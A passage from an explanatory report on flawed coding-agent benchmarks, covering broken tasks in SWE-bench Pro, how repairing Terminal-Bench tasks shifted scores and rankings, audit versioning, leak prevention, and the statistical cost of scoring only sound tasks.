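OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated checks with a final human review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249. The best published score at the time was 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were lax enough to pass an incomplete solution.

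Repairing tasks can change the scores more than the ranking. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and tested 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. The tests for these five had been rejecting valid solutions, and success rates on them rose from 15% or less to more than 50% after the repairs. The overall order was fairly robust to the faults, but a shift of three places could easily change which agent comes first.

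Audits need to be repeated, because 43% of the repaired tasks had problems caused by outside changes, such as updates to software packages or websites. Terminal-Bench's developers now number its versions to show whether old results remain valid, need regrading or need a complete rerun. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two whose solutions had become public. To limit leaks, OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately and password-protecting any that developers publish. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score that counts only the tasks that passed.

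That second score would come from fewer items, which usually makes it only modestly less precise. Removing 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks would leave about 510 and increase the standard error by 20%. For two models that score about 79%, the minimum detectable difference would rise from 4.2 points to about 5.
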